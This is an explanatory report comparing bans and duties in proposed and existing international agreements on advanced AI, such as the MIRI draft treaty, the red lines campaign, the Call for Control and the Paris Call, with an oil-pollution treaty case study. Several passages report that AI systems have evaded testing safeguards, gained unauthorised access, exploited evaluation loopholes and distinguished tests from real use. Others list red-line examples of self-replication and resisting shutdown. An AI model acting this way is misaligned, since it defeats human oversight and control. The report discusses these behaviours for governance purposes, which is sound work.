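# Prohibitions and Positive Obligations in International Agreements on Advanced AI

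## What is the difference between a prohibition and a positive obligation?

International agreements use two basic kinds of rule to control dangerous technologies. A prohibition forbids an act, an object or a level of activity. For example, a treaty might forbid its parties to make nerve gas or to train an AI model above a set size. A positive obligation, or duty for short, requires an act, such as testing a product before sale, reporting accidents or keeping a weapon under human control. Lawyers add the word "positive" because a prohibition is also an obligation to refrain from something.

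Most working treaties contain both prohibitions and positive obligations. For AI, the choice between them is still largely open. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, found that most international initiatives on AI were "soft law", meaning not legally binding, and asked where binding rules might apply: to particular uses of AI, to the development of the systems, or to the computer chips that developers need. A drafter could write a ban or a duty for any of these.

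The rules at issue mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write code, answer medical questions and plan a project, whereas older systems did a single job. Developers train such a model by running a computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

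*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years at full speed to do a quarter of that computation. Compute appeals to people who draft treaties in large part because a large training run takes a great many chips, and chips are physical objects that can be counted. Nobody has yet built artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the paper defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and nobody knows what scale of training would produce it.

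### One concern, written three ways

Suppose governments worry that an AI model could help someone with little training to make a pathogen. Companies already take the possibility seriously. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several of them released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A treaty could respond with any of these rules:

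- As a prohibition: no party shall release, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to release, an AI model that gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen.
- As a positive obligation: each party shall ensure that developers test every frontier model for such help, and shall report the results to the other parties.
- As a conditional prohibition: no party shall allow the release of a frontier model until independent testers have found that it gives no such help.

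A conditional prohibition is a ban that applies only under stated conditions. Some conditional prohibitions lift once somebody has met a stated duty, as in the pathogen example. Others take effect only once an activity crosses a stated threshold, such as a ban on training runs above some number of FLOP. Baker describes the first kind for AI, in which states might require safety tests before release and bar any system that fails until its developer can show it to be safe.

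### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties bind states, but private companies build almost all frontier models, so states would usually apply a treaty's rules to those companies through national law. A treaty could also place obligations on corporations directly, but Baker notes that this is less common in international law and that states would probably still be responsible for enforcement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a detailed example of that route, since it covers private chemical firms as well as government sites, according to the OPCW, the organisation that administers it. It shows that even a complete ban on a class of weapons can impose positive obligations on governments. Under Article VII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, each state must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that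 the convention forbids to the state itself, and must back this with criminal law that also applies to its nationals abroad. The state must also set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and the other parties, and must inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

The pathogen rule would follow much the same sequence. A parliament would make it an offence to release such a model, an agency would get the power to inspect companies, and the government would report these steps to the treaty body. If a company still broke the law, would the state have broken the treaty?

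A state is not automatically liable when a private company breaks the rules. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, a 2011 advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, dealt with this question for states that sponsor companies mining the deep seabed. Those states had a responsibility "to ensure" that the companies followed the rules. The judges read this as an obligation to deploy adequate means and do their utmost. They held that a company's violation does not by itself make the state liable, but that the state is responsible for its own failure to legislate, supervise and enforce. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) reasoned similarly in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, finding that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters even without proof that they acted on its behalf.

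That allocation seems sensible for seabed mining. It leaves a gap for a model that could help start an epidemic, because a diligent state whose company evaded the regulator may have complied with the treaty even though the harm occurred. Drafters can use stronger verbs, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of ASI within its borders. But it is doubtful that "prevents" adds much, because the ICJ treats the general duty to prevent significant environmental harm as a duty of effort, and in 2007 it read the duty to prevent genocide the same way. Drafters who wanted to make states responsible for every breach by a company would have to write that explicitly into the treaty.

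### Conduct and result

Those rulings rest on a distinction between obligations of conduct, which require a state to make a serious effort (the legal term is "due diligence"), and obligations of result, which require it to achieve a stated outcome.

The Paris Agreement on climate change contains both an obligation of result and an obligation of conduct in a single paragraph. Each party must prepare, communicate and maintain a national plan for cutting emissions, which the ICJ classed as an obligation of result in its climate opinion. A state that submits no plan is in breach, however hard it tried. An empty plan does not meet the obligation either, because the court held that the content matters. Each party must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving its plan. This is an obligation of conduct, so a state that misses its own target after real and adequate efforts has not breached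 it.

A prohibition or a positive obligation can require either a result or only effort. The two Paris rules are both positive obligations, but one requires a result and the other effort. Among prohibitions, "no party shall release such a model" requires a result, while "each party shall refrain, as far as practicable, from releasing such a model" requires only effort. In an AI treaty, a duty to hand over test results by 1 March would be an obligation of result, and a duty to work towards reliable human control would be an obligation of conduct.

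The ICJ cautioned that the distinction between prohibitions and positive obligations is not watertight and that neither type is inherently more onerous. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafted the standard rules on state responsibility, says the distinction may help determine when a breach has occurred. This is useful in an AI treaty because a missing document is enough to show a breach of some rules, while others require someone to judge whether a government tried hard enough, and governments will disagree about that.

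### Where the line blurs

The rule "no release without a test" can be described as a prohibition on untested releases, or as a positive obligation on anyone who wants to release a model to test it first. Both descriptions are correct, and neither is more fundamental.

The law of state responsibility does not depend on a distinction between prohibitions and positive obligations. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, which the United Nations circulated in draft in 2001, a state can breach an obligation by acting or by failing to act. The commentary sees no difference in principle between the two and notes that cases about omissions are at least as numerous. Some breaches combine an act and an omission. The commentary's example is a Hague convention of 1907, which requires a neutral state that lays mines off its own coast to notify the other parties. A state breaches this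 rule only if it lays mines and fails to give notice. Similarly, a state would breach a rule requiring tests before an AI model's release only if it released a model without testing it.

Campaigners for AI "red lines" also mix prohibitions with positive obligations. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions. Yet its biological example is a requirement that AI systems be designed to refuse every request for help with making biological weapons. The essay also proposes a large duty to accompany the bans, under which developers would have to prove before deployment that their systems will stay within the red lines, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show a very low probability of failure before switching it on.

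### What still differs

In practice the forms come apart over what counts as a breach, who has to produce evidence, and what happens if nobody acts. Applied to the pathogen rules, the differences look like this:

| | Prohibition | Positive obligation | Conditional prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What breaks the rule | Releasing a model that gives the help, tested or not | Failing to test or report, even if the model is harmless | Releasing a model before it passes, even if it is harmless |
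| Who must produce evidence | Usually whoever alleges a breach | The party that owes the test and the report | Whoever wants the release to go ahead |
| If nobody acts | Everyone complies | The party is in breach, and the model may be on sale | The model stays unreleased |

A developer could test a model, find that it can guide a novice through making a virus, report this and release the model anyway, all without breaking the duty to test and report as worded above. Testing and reporting only produce information, so another rule is needed to determine what happens next. The plain ban does cover the dangerous release, but applying it requires someone to first show what the model can do, which may be unknown if nobody is required to test it.

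The burden of proof is the least fixed of these differences, because drafters can shift it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the parties would assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. An accuser would then have to prove that the developer exceeded the limits, but not what it intended.

A conditional prohibition depends nearly entirely on the quality of its test. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder, since models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A false pass would lift the ban on a model that the parties wanted to stop. A very strict test, on the other hand, may be impossible to pass. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* answers "probably they cannot" to the question of whether developers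 of today's large language models can prove that their systems will not cross a red line. If that is right, a ban that lifts only on proof would for now amount to a full prohibition. The strictness of the rule would then depend less on its form than on the standard of proof, which negotiators may well leave to a technical annex.

### Three criteria for comparing them

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping its commitments. A rule does well on this criterion if outsiders can detect a serious breach early enough to respond, including a breach at a site that the party never declared. An honest party should also be able to show that it is complying without revealing too much sensitive information. Scher and colleagues list leaks of such information among the risks of their own inspection scheme.

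A rule does well on agreement if the few states that host frontier developers accept it as binding, it changes their behavior, and they stay in. The number of signatures is a poor measure, because governments readily sign texts that require nothing of them. Wider membership matters too, though it may come later. Baker expects a small group of states to reach consensus more easily than the whole world, but with less legitimacy, because the harms would extend beyond the members' borders. States with little AI industry might want a share of the technology's benefits in return for joining.

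Keeping current means that the rule still covers the dangerous activity as technology changes, without covering much that is harmless or requiring new treaty negotiations. Fixed numbers can become outdated. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data quickly raise the capability of models trained with a given amount of compute, so a threshold that looks cautious when diplomats sign it may allow much more capable systems a few years later. Duties of effort adapt more easily. ITLOS held that measures which were once diligent enough may become inadequate in light of new scientific or technological knowledge, and that riskier activities call for a stricter standard. This flexibility also makes such duties harder to verify, because whether a government did its utmost is open to argument, while an inspector can check a count of operations against a fixed limit.

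## What bans and what duties have been proposed for advanced AI?

Researchers and campaigners have written nearly all the proposals to ban some part of advanced AI. The proposed bans range from a one-sentence public statement to a fifteen-article draft treaty with many numerical limits. Governments have mostly endorsed duties, such as testing and incident reporting, mainly in non-binding texts. The duties that heads of government endorsed in the autumn of 2026 contain no numerical limits.

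### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, mainly proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems using more than an agreed amount of compute. It also covered emergency plans and protection for whistleblowers. The later draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, also centers on a compute limit and adds controls on chips and research.

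Scher and colleagues support a ban because they think developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds ASI. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If it isn't solved in time, they think human extinction could follow, and they would regard even a 10% chance of that as unacceptable. They concede that bans are "not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" but defend this one because a single misaligned ASI, built anywhere, could do irreversible harm. For the same reason, they want the ban to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

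The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

Article I forbids every party to develop or deploy ASI. Nobody could enforce that sentence by itself, since nobody knows which training run would produce ASI. The later articles therefore forbid things that come earlier and that inspectors have some hope of measuring. For training, the limits are:

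- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval in advance and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no approval and report nothing.
- Nobody may give a model that predates the treaty more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Their upper limit is slightly below the frontier of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at that time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By their count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. They set it there to leave a margin for better algorithms, and they point out that arms treaties have also set limits below what states already possessed.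 Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

The lower limit is based on the hardware a hobbyist could own. Sixteen H100 chips perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in sustained use, so they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, which few people would do by accident. Older models have a separate limit because developers have already published the weights (the internal numbers that make up a trained model) of many of them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could forbid anyone to improve them with a large amount of new training.

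Training runs in the middle band would need approval and monitoring. If a company wanted to train a translation model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, its government would first report the run to the technical body, estimate the compute, and provide supervised access to all the code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The company could use only training techniques on an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if those copies showed worrying abilities.

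So runs in the middle band are conditionally prohibited. Even above 10²⁴ FLOP, where runs are banned, the technical body could authorise some for purposes such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

#### Chips

A training limit would achieve little if a developer could build a secret data centre, so Article V would require each party to place every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a facility it has declared to the technical body. An undeclared cluster of at most that size would need about two years to reach the upper training limit. Owners could keep their chips, and companies could keep running existing AI services on them. But inspectors would have continuous access, and if they could not determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

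Scher and colleagues argue that locating chips that companies have already bought is worth the trouble, even though newer chips will soon outnumber them. They say the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a hidden stock could matter even if it were a small share of the world total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would reassure anyone, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

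The agreement would place new chips under supervision at the factory. The parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between parties, but sales of chip-making machines would need the consensus of the Executive Council. The rule for machines is stricter because a chip is useful for a few years, whereas a country that acquired a chip industry and then left the agreement could produce chips for much longer.

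#### Research

The most contentious ban is on research. Article VIII covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run across sites that escape monitoring, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would class some of this work as "controlled", which governments would have to monitor, and the rest as "prohibited", which nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

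Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they include one because they expect a limit on compute alone to fail. By the estimate they use, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today. A single discovery can also bring years of such progress at once. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold. A future method unlike today's deep learning might need so little compute that controls on chips would no longer help.

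That reasoning is sound if the aim is to hold AI at a fixed level for decades, but the resulting rule is much vaguer than the limits on training. An inspector can check those limits by multiplying chips by hours, whereas deciding whether a new training method "would materially advance toward ASI" requires judging where research is heading, and specialists will disagree. The rule may also conflict with free speech law in some countries. One of the draft's main precedents is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. It remains unsettled whether the US constitution permits this.

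#### The duties behind the ban

Articles I, IV and VIII contain the main bans. Duties on the parties appear in at least eight of the fifteen articles, and several have deadlines, as the draft and MIRI's *Summary* of it set out:

- Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each party must find its large chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of their location, type and quantity.
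- At least every 90 days, it must update the register.
- At least 14 days before anyone moves AI chips, it must notify the technical body, which has to approve the move.
- Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, it must file the report described above.
- Within five days of an inquiry about a suspected breach, it must respond.
- Twelve months before leaving the treaty, it must give notice, and then cooperate while the others make sure that it does not keep the means to pursue ASI.

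Each government would also have to set up or empower an agency to penalise forbidden research, protect whistleblowers, and let the other parties gather intelligence without interference. A country that trained no models and did no AI research would still breach the treaty if it failed to register a data centre. Most officials carrying out the ban would mainly do paperwork and inspections.

Article XII would also permit parties to respond to credible evidence that somebody was trying to build ASI. They could impose sanctions and visa bans, and in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives, they could launch targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities. They could take these measures even against countries that never joined.

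The authors acknowledge that the treaty would have drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments would gain powers over data centres and researchers that they could abuse. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty did not exist when they wrote, and suggest approaching it in stages, beginning with transparency.

A more technical weakness is that the draft mainly controls the training of new models rather than the use of existing ones. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the day did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of ASI much just by being run. Once models can do a substantial part of AI research, the treaty would also have to control how people use them, which Scher and colleagues expect to require far more intrusive checks. The draft is meant to last for decades,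 but its focus on training depends on what models could do in 2025.

### Red lines

Other campaigners propose banning certain AI behaviours or uses. The best known example is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched around the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with over 90 organisations.

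The signatories urge governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They do not endorse a particular list, which the organisers want scientists and diplomats to work out. The organisers do offer examples. Some concern uses of AI:

- letting an AI system decide on the launch of nuclear weapons
- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control
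- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deploying systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking to a human

Others concern the behaviour or abilities of the systems themselves:

- helping someone to develop weapons of mass destruction
- replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation
- continuing to run when people have lost control and want to shut them down

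Several of these bans would require a developer to take positive steps. A company could comply with the rule on deception by having its chatbot disclose that it is an AI. The rule on shutdown would require it to build a reliable off switch. The organisers' entry on children includes compulsory assessments before release and continuous monitoring afterwards.

The campaign can point to earlier commitments by governments, though most are weak. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not a treaty. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was also only a political statement, but it matters more than most because of who made it. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it prohibits a class of uses that it treats as an unacceptable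 risk.

Companies have also set limits for themselves. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless adequately mitigated. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development if a model reaches a critical level of ability in cyberattacks and the company has not yet specified adequate safeguards. Such a rule works as a conditional ban, but the company that wrote it also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

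#### Will governments meet the 2026 deadline?

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. By early December 2026 they had not concluded the kind of international agreement the campaign wants, and neither of that autumn's two joint declarations on frontier AI opens negotiations on a ban.

The organisers' timetable was always more modest than their headline demand. By the end of 2026, they envisaged either a UN General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers launching them. They also hoped states would endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. In their account of progress since the launch, they describe contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in five countries, but do not mention any such endorsement.

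According to the organisers, the same six concerns came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and child safety. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to negotiate a list, but the campaign convened the workshops itself, and people who accept an invitation to discuss red lines probably favour having some. Governments that share a concern may also fail to agree on a rule. For example, they may all worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks but want to keep the capability for themselves.

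### Superintelligence and self-improvement

A month after the red lines campaign began, researchers, public figures and members of the public began signing a much shorter statement on superintelligence, and tens of thousands had signed by late 2025. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (quoted in Scher et al.). This is a conditional prohibition, but the signatories did not specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

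Scher and colleagues present their treaty as one way to carry out that demand. They suggest governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves, and once experts agree that the researchers' methods work on ASI. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project. They leave the exact conditions open to debate.

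In September 2026 AI Safety Connect, a civil society group that has also signed the red lines call, issued a statement on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Scher and colleagues treat this possibility as one of the main reasons to act early. They warn that if AI systems took over AI research, a feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

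A ban on self-improvement would be hard to draft. Developers already use AI to write code, some of which goes into building the next model, so a ban on all AI contributions to AI research would outlaw ordinary work. The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* avoids this by forbidding only systems that could improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". That wording would cover a runaway model, but a developer that wanted its system to improve itself could comply by authorising it to do so.

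The MIRI draft would cover most AI self-improvement without a separate article on it. Any process that adjusts a model's parameters counts as training, and the ban on research has no exception for work done by machines. A model that improved the software around it without retraining could stay within the training limits, so inspectors would have to discover that it had been doing forbidden research.

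### The Call for Control

The main intergovernmental texts of autumn 2026 consist of duties. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, initiated the earlier of them, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. The leaders explain that capable AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They declare that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and then make requests of three groups:

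- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
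- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

"Mandatory" is the strongest word in the Call, but its placement is odd. Only a government can make testing compulsory for every company, yet the paragraph addressed to governments does not explicitly ask them to pass such a law. The leaders may well have had legislation in mind, but a government that signed the Call has not promised to introduce any.

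The Call's thresholds are also much weaker than those in the MIRI draft, which requires a developer that reaches the upper limit to stop. Under the Call, a model that crossed a capability threshold would prompt a meeting of states. The Call does not specify the thresholds, and the institution that would convene the meeting does not exist yet.

The Call launched with signatures from 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), a press release from the Finnish president's office. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Two of the leaders were from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. The Call stayed open to more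 leaders, and a day later Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies jointly signed a longer declaration. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the version from the French presidency, which hosted the event. The signatories made three broad commitments on evaluation, responsibility, and information sharing.

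The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) agreed to build a common framework for assessing frontier models and managing their risks. The declaration singles out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from growing autonomy, including loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This is one of the more concrete duties in the text, because outsiders could check whether the repository exists and who has contributed to it.

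On responsibility, the signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, combined with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on the country. A company whose national authorities have set no standard for frontier models has nothing to comply with. Developers took on some further duties of their own:

- They will disclose the abilities, limitations and known risks of their models.
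- They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will put in place mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

Unlike rules on release, the promise on shutdown covers the period before release, when a model can already cause harm inside the company training it. However, the companies promised only to have the mechanism, and did not commit to using it in any specific circumstances. The words "within their control" also exclude copies that other people run after a developer publishes a model's weights. The signatories acknowledge the risk that users may remove the safeguards from such copies, but they accept no specific duty to address it.

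The Paris Call's wording on outside evaluation is weaker than that of the Call for Control. Developers promise to support such evaluation "where appropriate" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts within seven weeks, first calling for mandatory testing and then joining companies in this qualified promise. One of many differences between the texts is that the companies that would bear the duty signed the Paris Call themselves.

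The section on incidents opens with a commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. In the details, however, the signatory governments only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no reporting deadline and do not specify who must report to whom. They do commit to offering confidential channels through which employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

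Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call is too weak. CeSIA helps run the red lines campaign and would have preferred a different kind of text, but the wording supports its complaint. The declaration contains no penalties, dates or limits on what anyone may build.

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl, the Dutch government's site, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom a day later. The companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes Sakana AI and four civil society signatories, one of which is AI Safety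 Connect.

In the Canadian version, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The French and Dutch versions add verification to that list, but none of the commitments that follow specifies who would verify what.

Neither the United States nor China appears among the Paris signatories or the Call for Control's initial signatories. Two leading American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, did sign in Paris, so the duties there apply to some frontier companies whose government has not endorsed those duties.

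### The Council of Europe convention

One international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI and as essentially technology-neutral.

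The convention consists almost entirely of duties. Parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could comply by considering a ban in good faith and deciding against it.

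These duties apply most directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies, but has some choice about how. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Research and development are also largely exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The convention sets no limit on training and has no special rule for frontier models, so most of its provisions might not apply to a developer training an extremely capable model.

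The convention binds only the signatories that ratify it. It enters into force about three months after five have ratified, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. An American signature therefore creates no duty to carry out the convention's terms unless the United States also ratifies it.

### The texts compared

| Text | What it forbids | What it requires | Whom it binds | In force? |
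|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty (2023) | Developing AI above an agreed compute cap | Emergency plans and protection for whistleblowers | Nobody yet; states that joined | No, a proposal |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty (2025) | ASI, training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unapproved training above 10²² FLOP, large undeclared chip clusters and some research | Chip registers, advance reports, inspections and a national enforcement agency | Nobody yet; states that joined, and companies through national law | No, a proposal |
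| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) | No fixed list; examples include AI control of nuclear launches and unauthorised self-replication | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | Nobody | No, a public appeal |
| Statement on superintelligence (2025) | Developing superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | Nothing further | Nobody | No, a public appeal |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Nothing | Testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and shared incident reports | Nobody; leaders endorsed it politically | No, a political appeal |
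| Paris Call (November 2026) | Nothing | Disclosure of risks, shutdown mechanisms, published evaluations and channels for whistleblowers | Nobody in law; the signatory states and companies made political promises | Signed, without legal force |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Nothing outright; parties must consider bans on some uses | Risk management, protection of human rights and remedies | States that ratify, and the European Union if it does | Once five signatories, including three Council members, have ratified |

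## Are some forms of treaty rule easier to check and obey than others?

None of the AI texts has a compliance record yet, so the evidence must come from older treaties. Most of it is hard to interpret, because treaties with different rules usually also differ in their members and the problems they address. Oil shipping is an exception because, from around 1980, tankers faced two international rules against the same kind of pollution. One limited how much oil a crew could discharge at sea, and the other required the owner to install equipment. *Regime design matters* (Mitchell, 1994) compared how well the industry obeyed each.

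### One fleet, two rules

After a tanker delivered its cargo, some oil stuck to its tank walls. The crew filled some tanks with seawater as ballast and washed out others, then pumped the oily water into the sea because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, put the leftover oil at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. The world's tankers discharged a million tons of oil or more each year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

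Governments agreed limits on these discharges in 1969. The limits took effect in 1978 and later became part of MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships:

- Within 50 miles of a coast, a tanker may discharge only water that leaves no visible trace of oil.
- Farther out, it may discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile.
- Over the whole voyage back to the loading port, it may discharge no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

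The last limit allows a tanker that carries 150,000 tons to discharge 10 tons of oil, though about 600 tons would be stuck to its tanks. Crews could get close to this limit without new equipment. They could collect the oily water in one tank, let the oil float to the top, drain the water from underneath and load the next cargo on top of what was left.

The equipment rule covered two technologies. Segregated ballast tanks have their own pipes, so ballast water never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of the crude oil they carry, so most of the residue is unloaded with the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and newer ones needed both.

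Judging by cost and politics, the discharge limits looked more likely to succeed than the requirement for segregated tanks. Governments had adopted the limits unanimously, oil companies had helped to design them, and careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 of oil per voyage. Segregated tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and earned the owner nothing. Most shipping states objected to them. Many eventually accepted the rule because the United States was threatening to impose its own, and because they feared a requirement for double hulls, which would have cost even more. In 1978 one analyst predicted that compliance would be "negligible".

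Nearly every tanker owner complied. Mitchell's article, reprinted in abridged form in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2006), used a commercial register of the large tankers afloat at the end of 1991. At least one of the two technologies was present on 94% of tankers built before 1980. Segregated tanks were present on 98% of those built between 1980 and 1982, and 98% of newer tankers had both technologies.

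Crews obeyed the discharge limits much less. In industry surveys from 1972 to 1977, discharges from oil companies' tankers always averaged at least three times the upcoming limit. Independent owners, who ran two-thirds of the fleet, discharged about thirty times that limit. They had little reason to save oil, because customers paid for the amount loaded, not delivered.

The figures for the discharge limit are less reliable than those for the equipment rule. The oil companies stopped their surveys in 1977, a year before the limit took legal effect. For later years Mitchell relied partly on studies by the US National Academy of Sciences, whose experts assumed that half the fleet was breaking the limit in 1981 and 15–20% in 1989. Admissions by shipowners and sightings of oil slicks also pointed to frequent violations. If the assumptions are roughly right, the gap in compliance between the two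 rules narrowed a lot during the 1980s. The equipment may explain part of that, since a ship with segregated tanks has much less oily water to discharge.

High compliance can also mean that a treaty required little. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. This objection partly applies to crude oil washing, which saved owners about $9,000 per voyage and which many oil companies adopted before they had to. It applies much less to segregated tanks. When owners of older ships had a choice, they fitted crude oil washing on 89% of the ships and segregated tanks on only 36%, but almost every owner who had to install segregated tanks did so. American pressure is a better explanation for why governments adopted the rule than for why owners obeyed it, because the United States took less than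 20% of the world's oil imports and owners could have refitted only the ships that served American ports.

### Why owners obeyed the costlier rule

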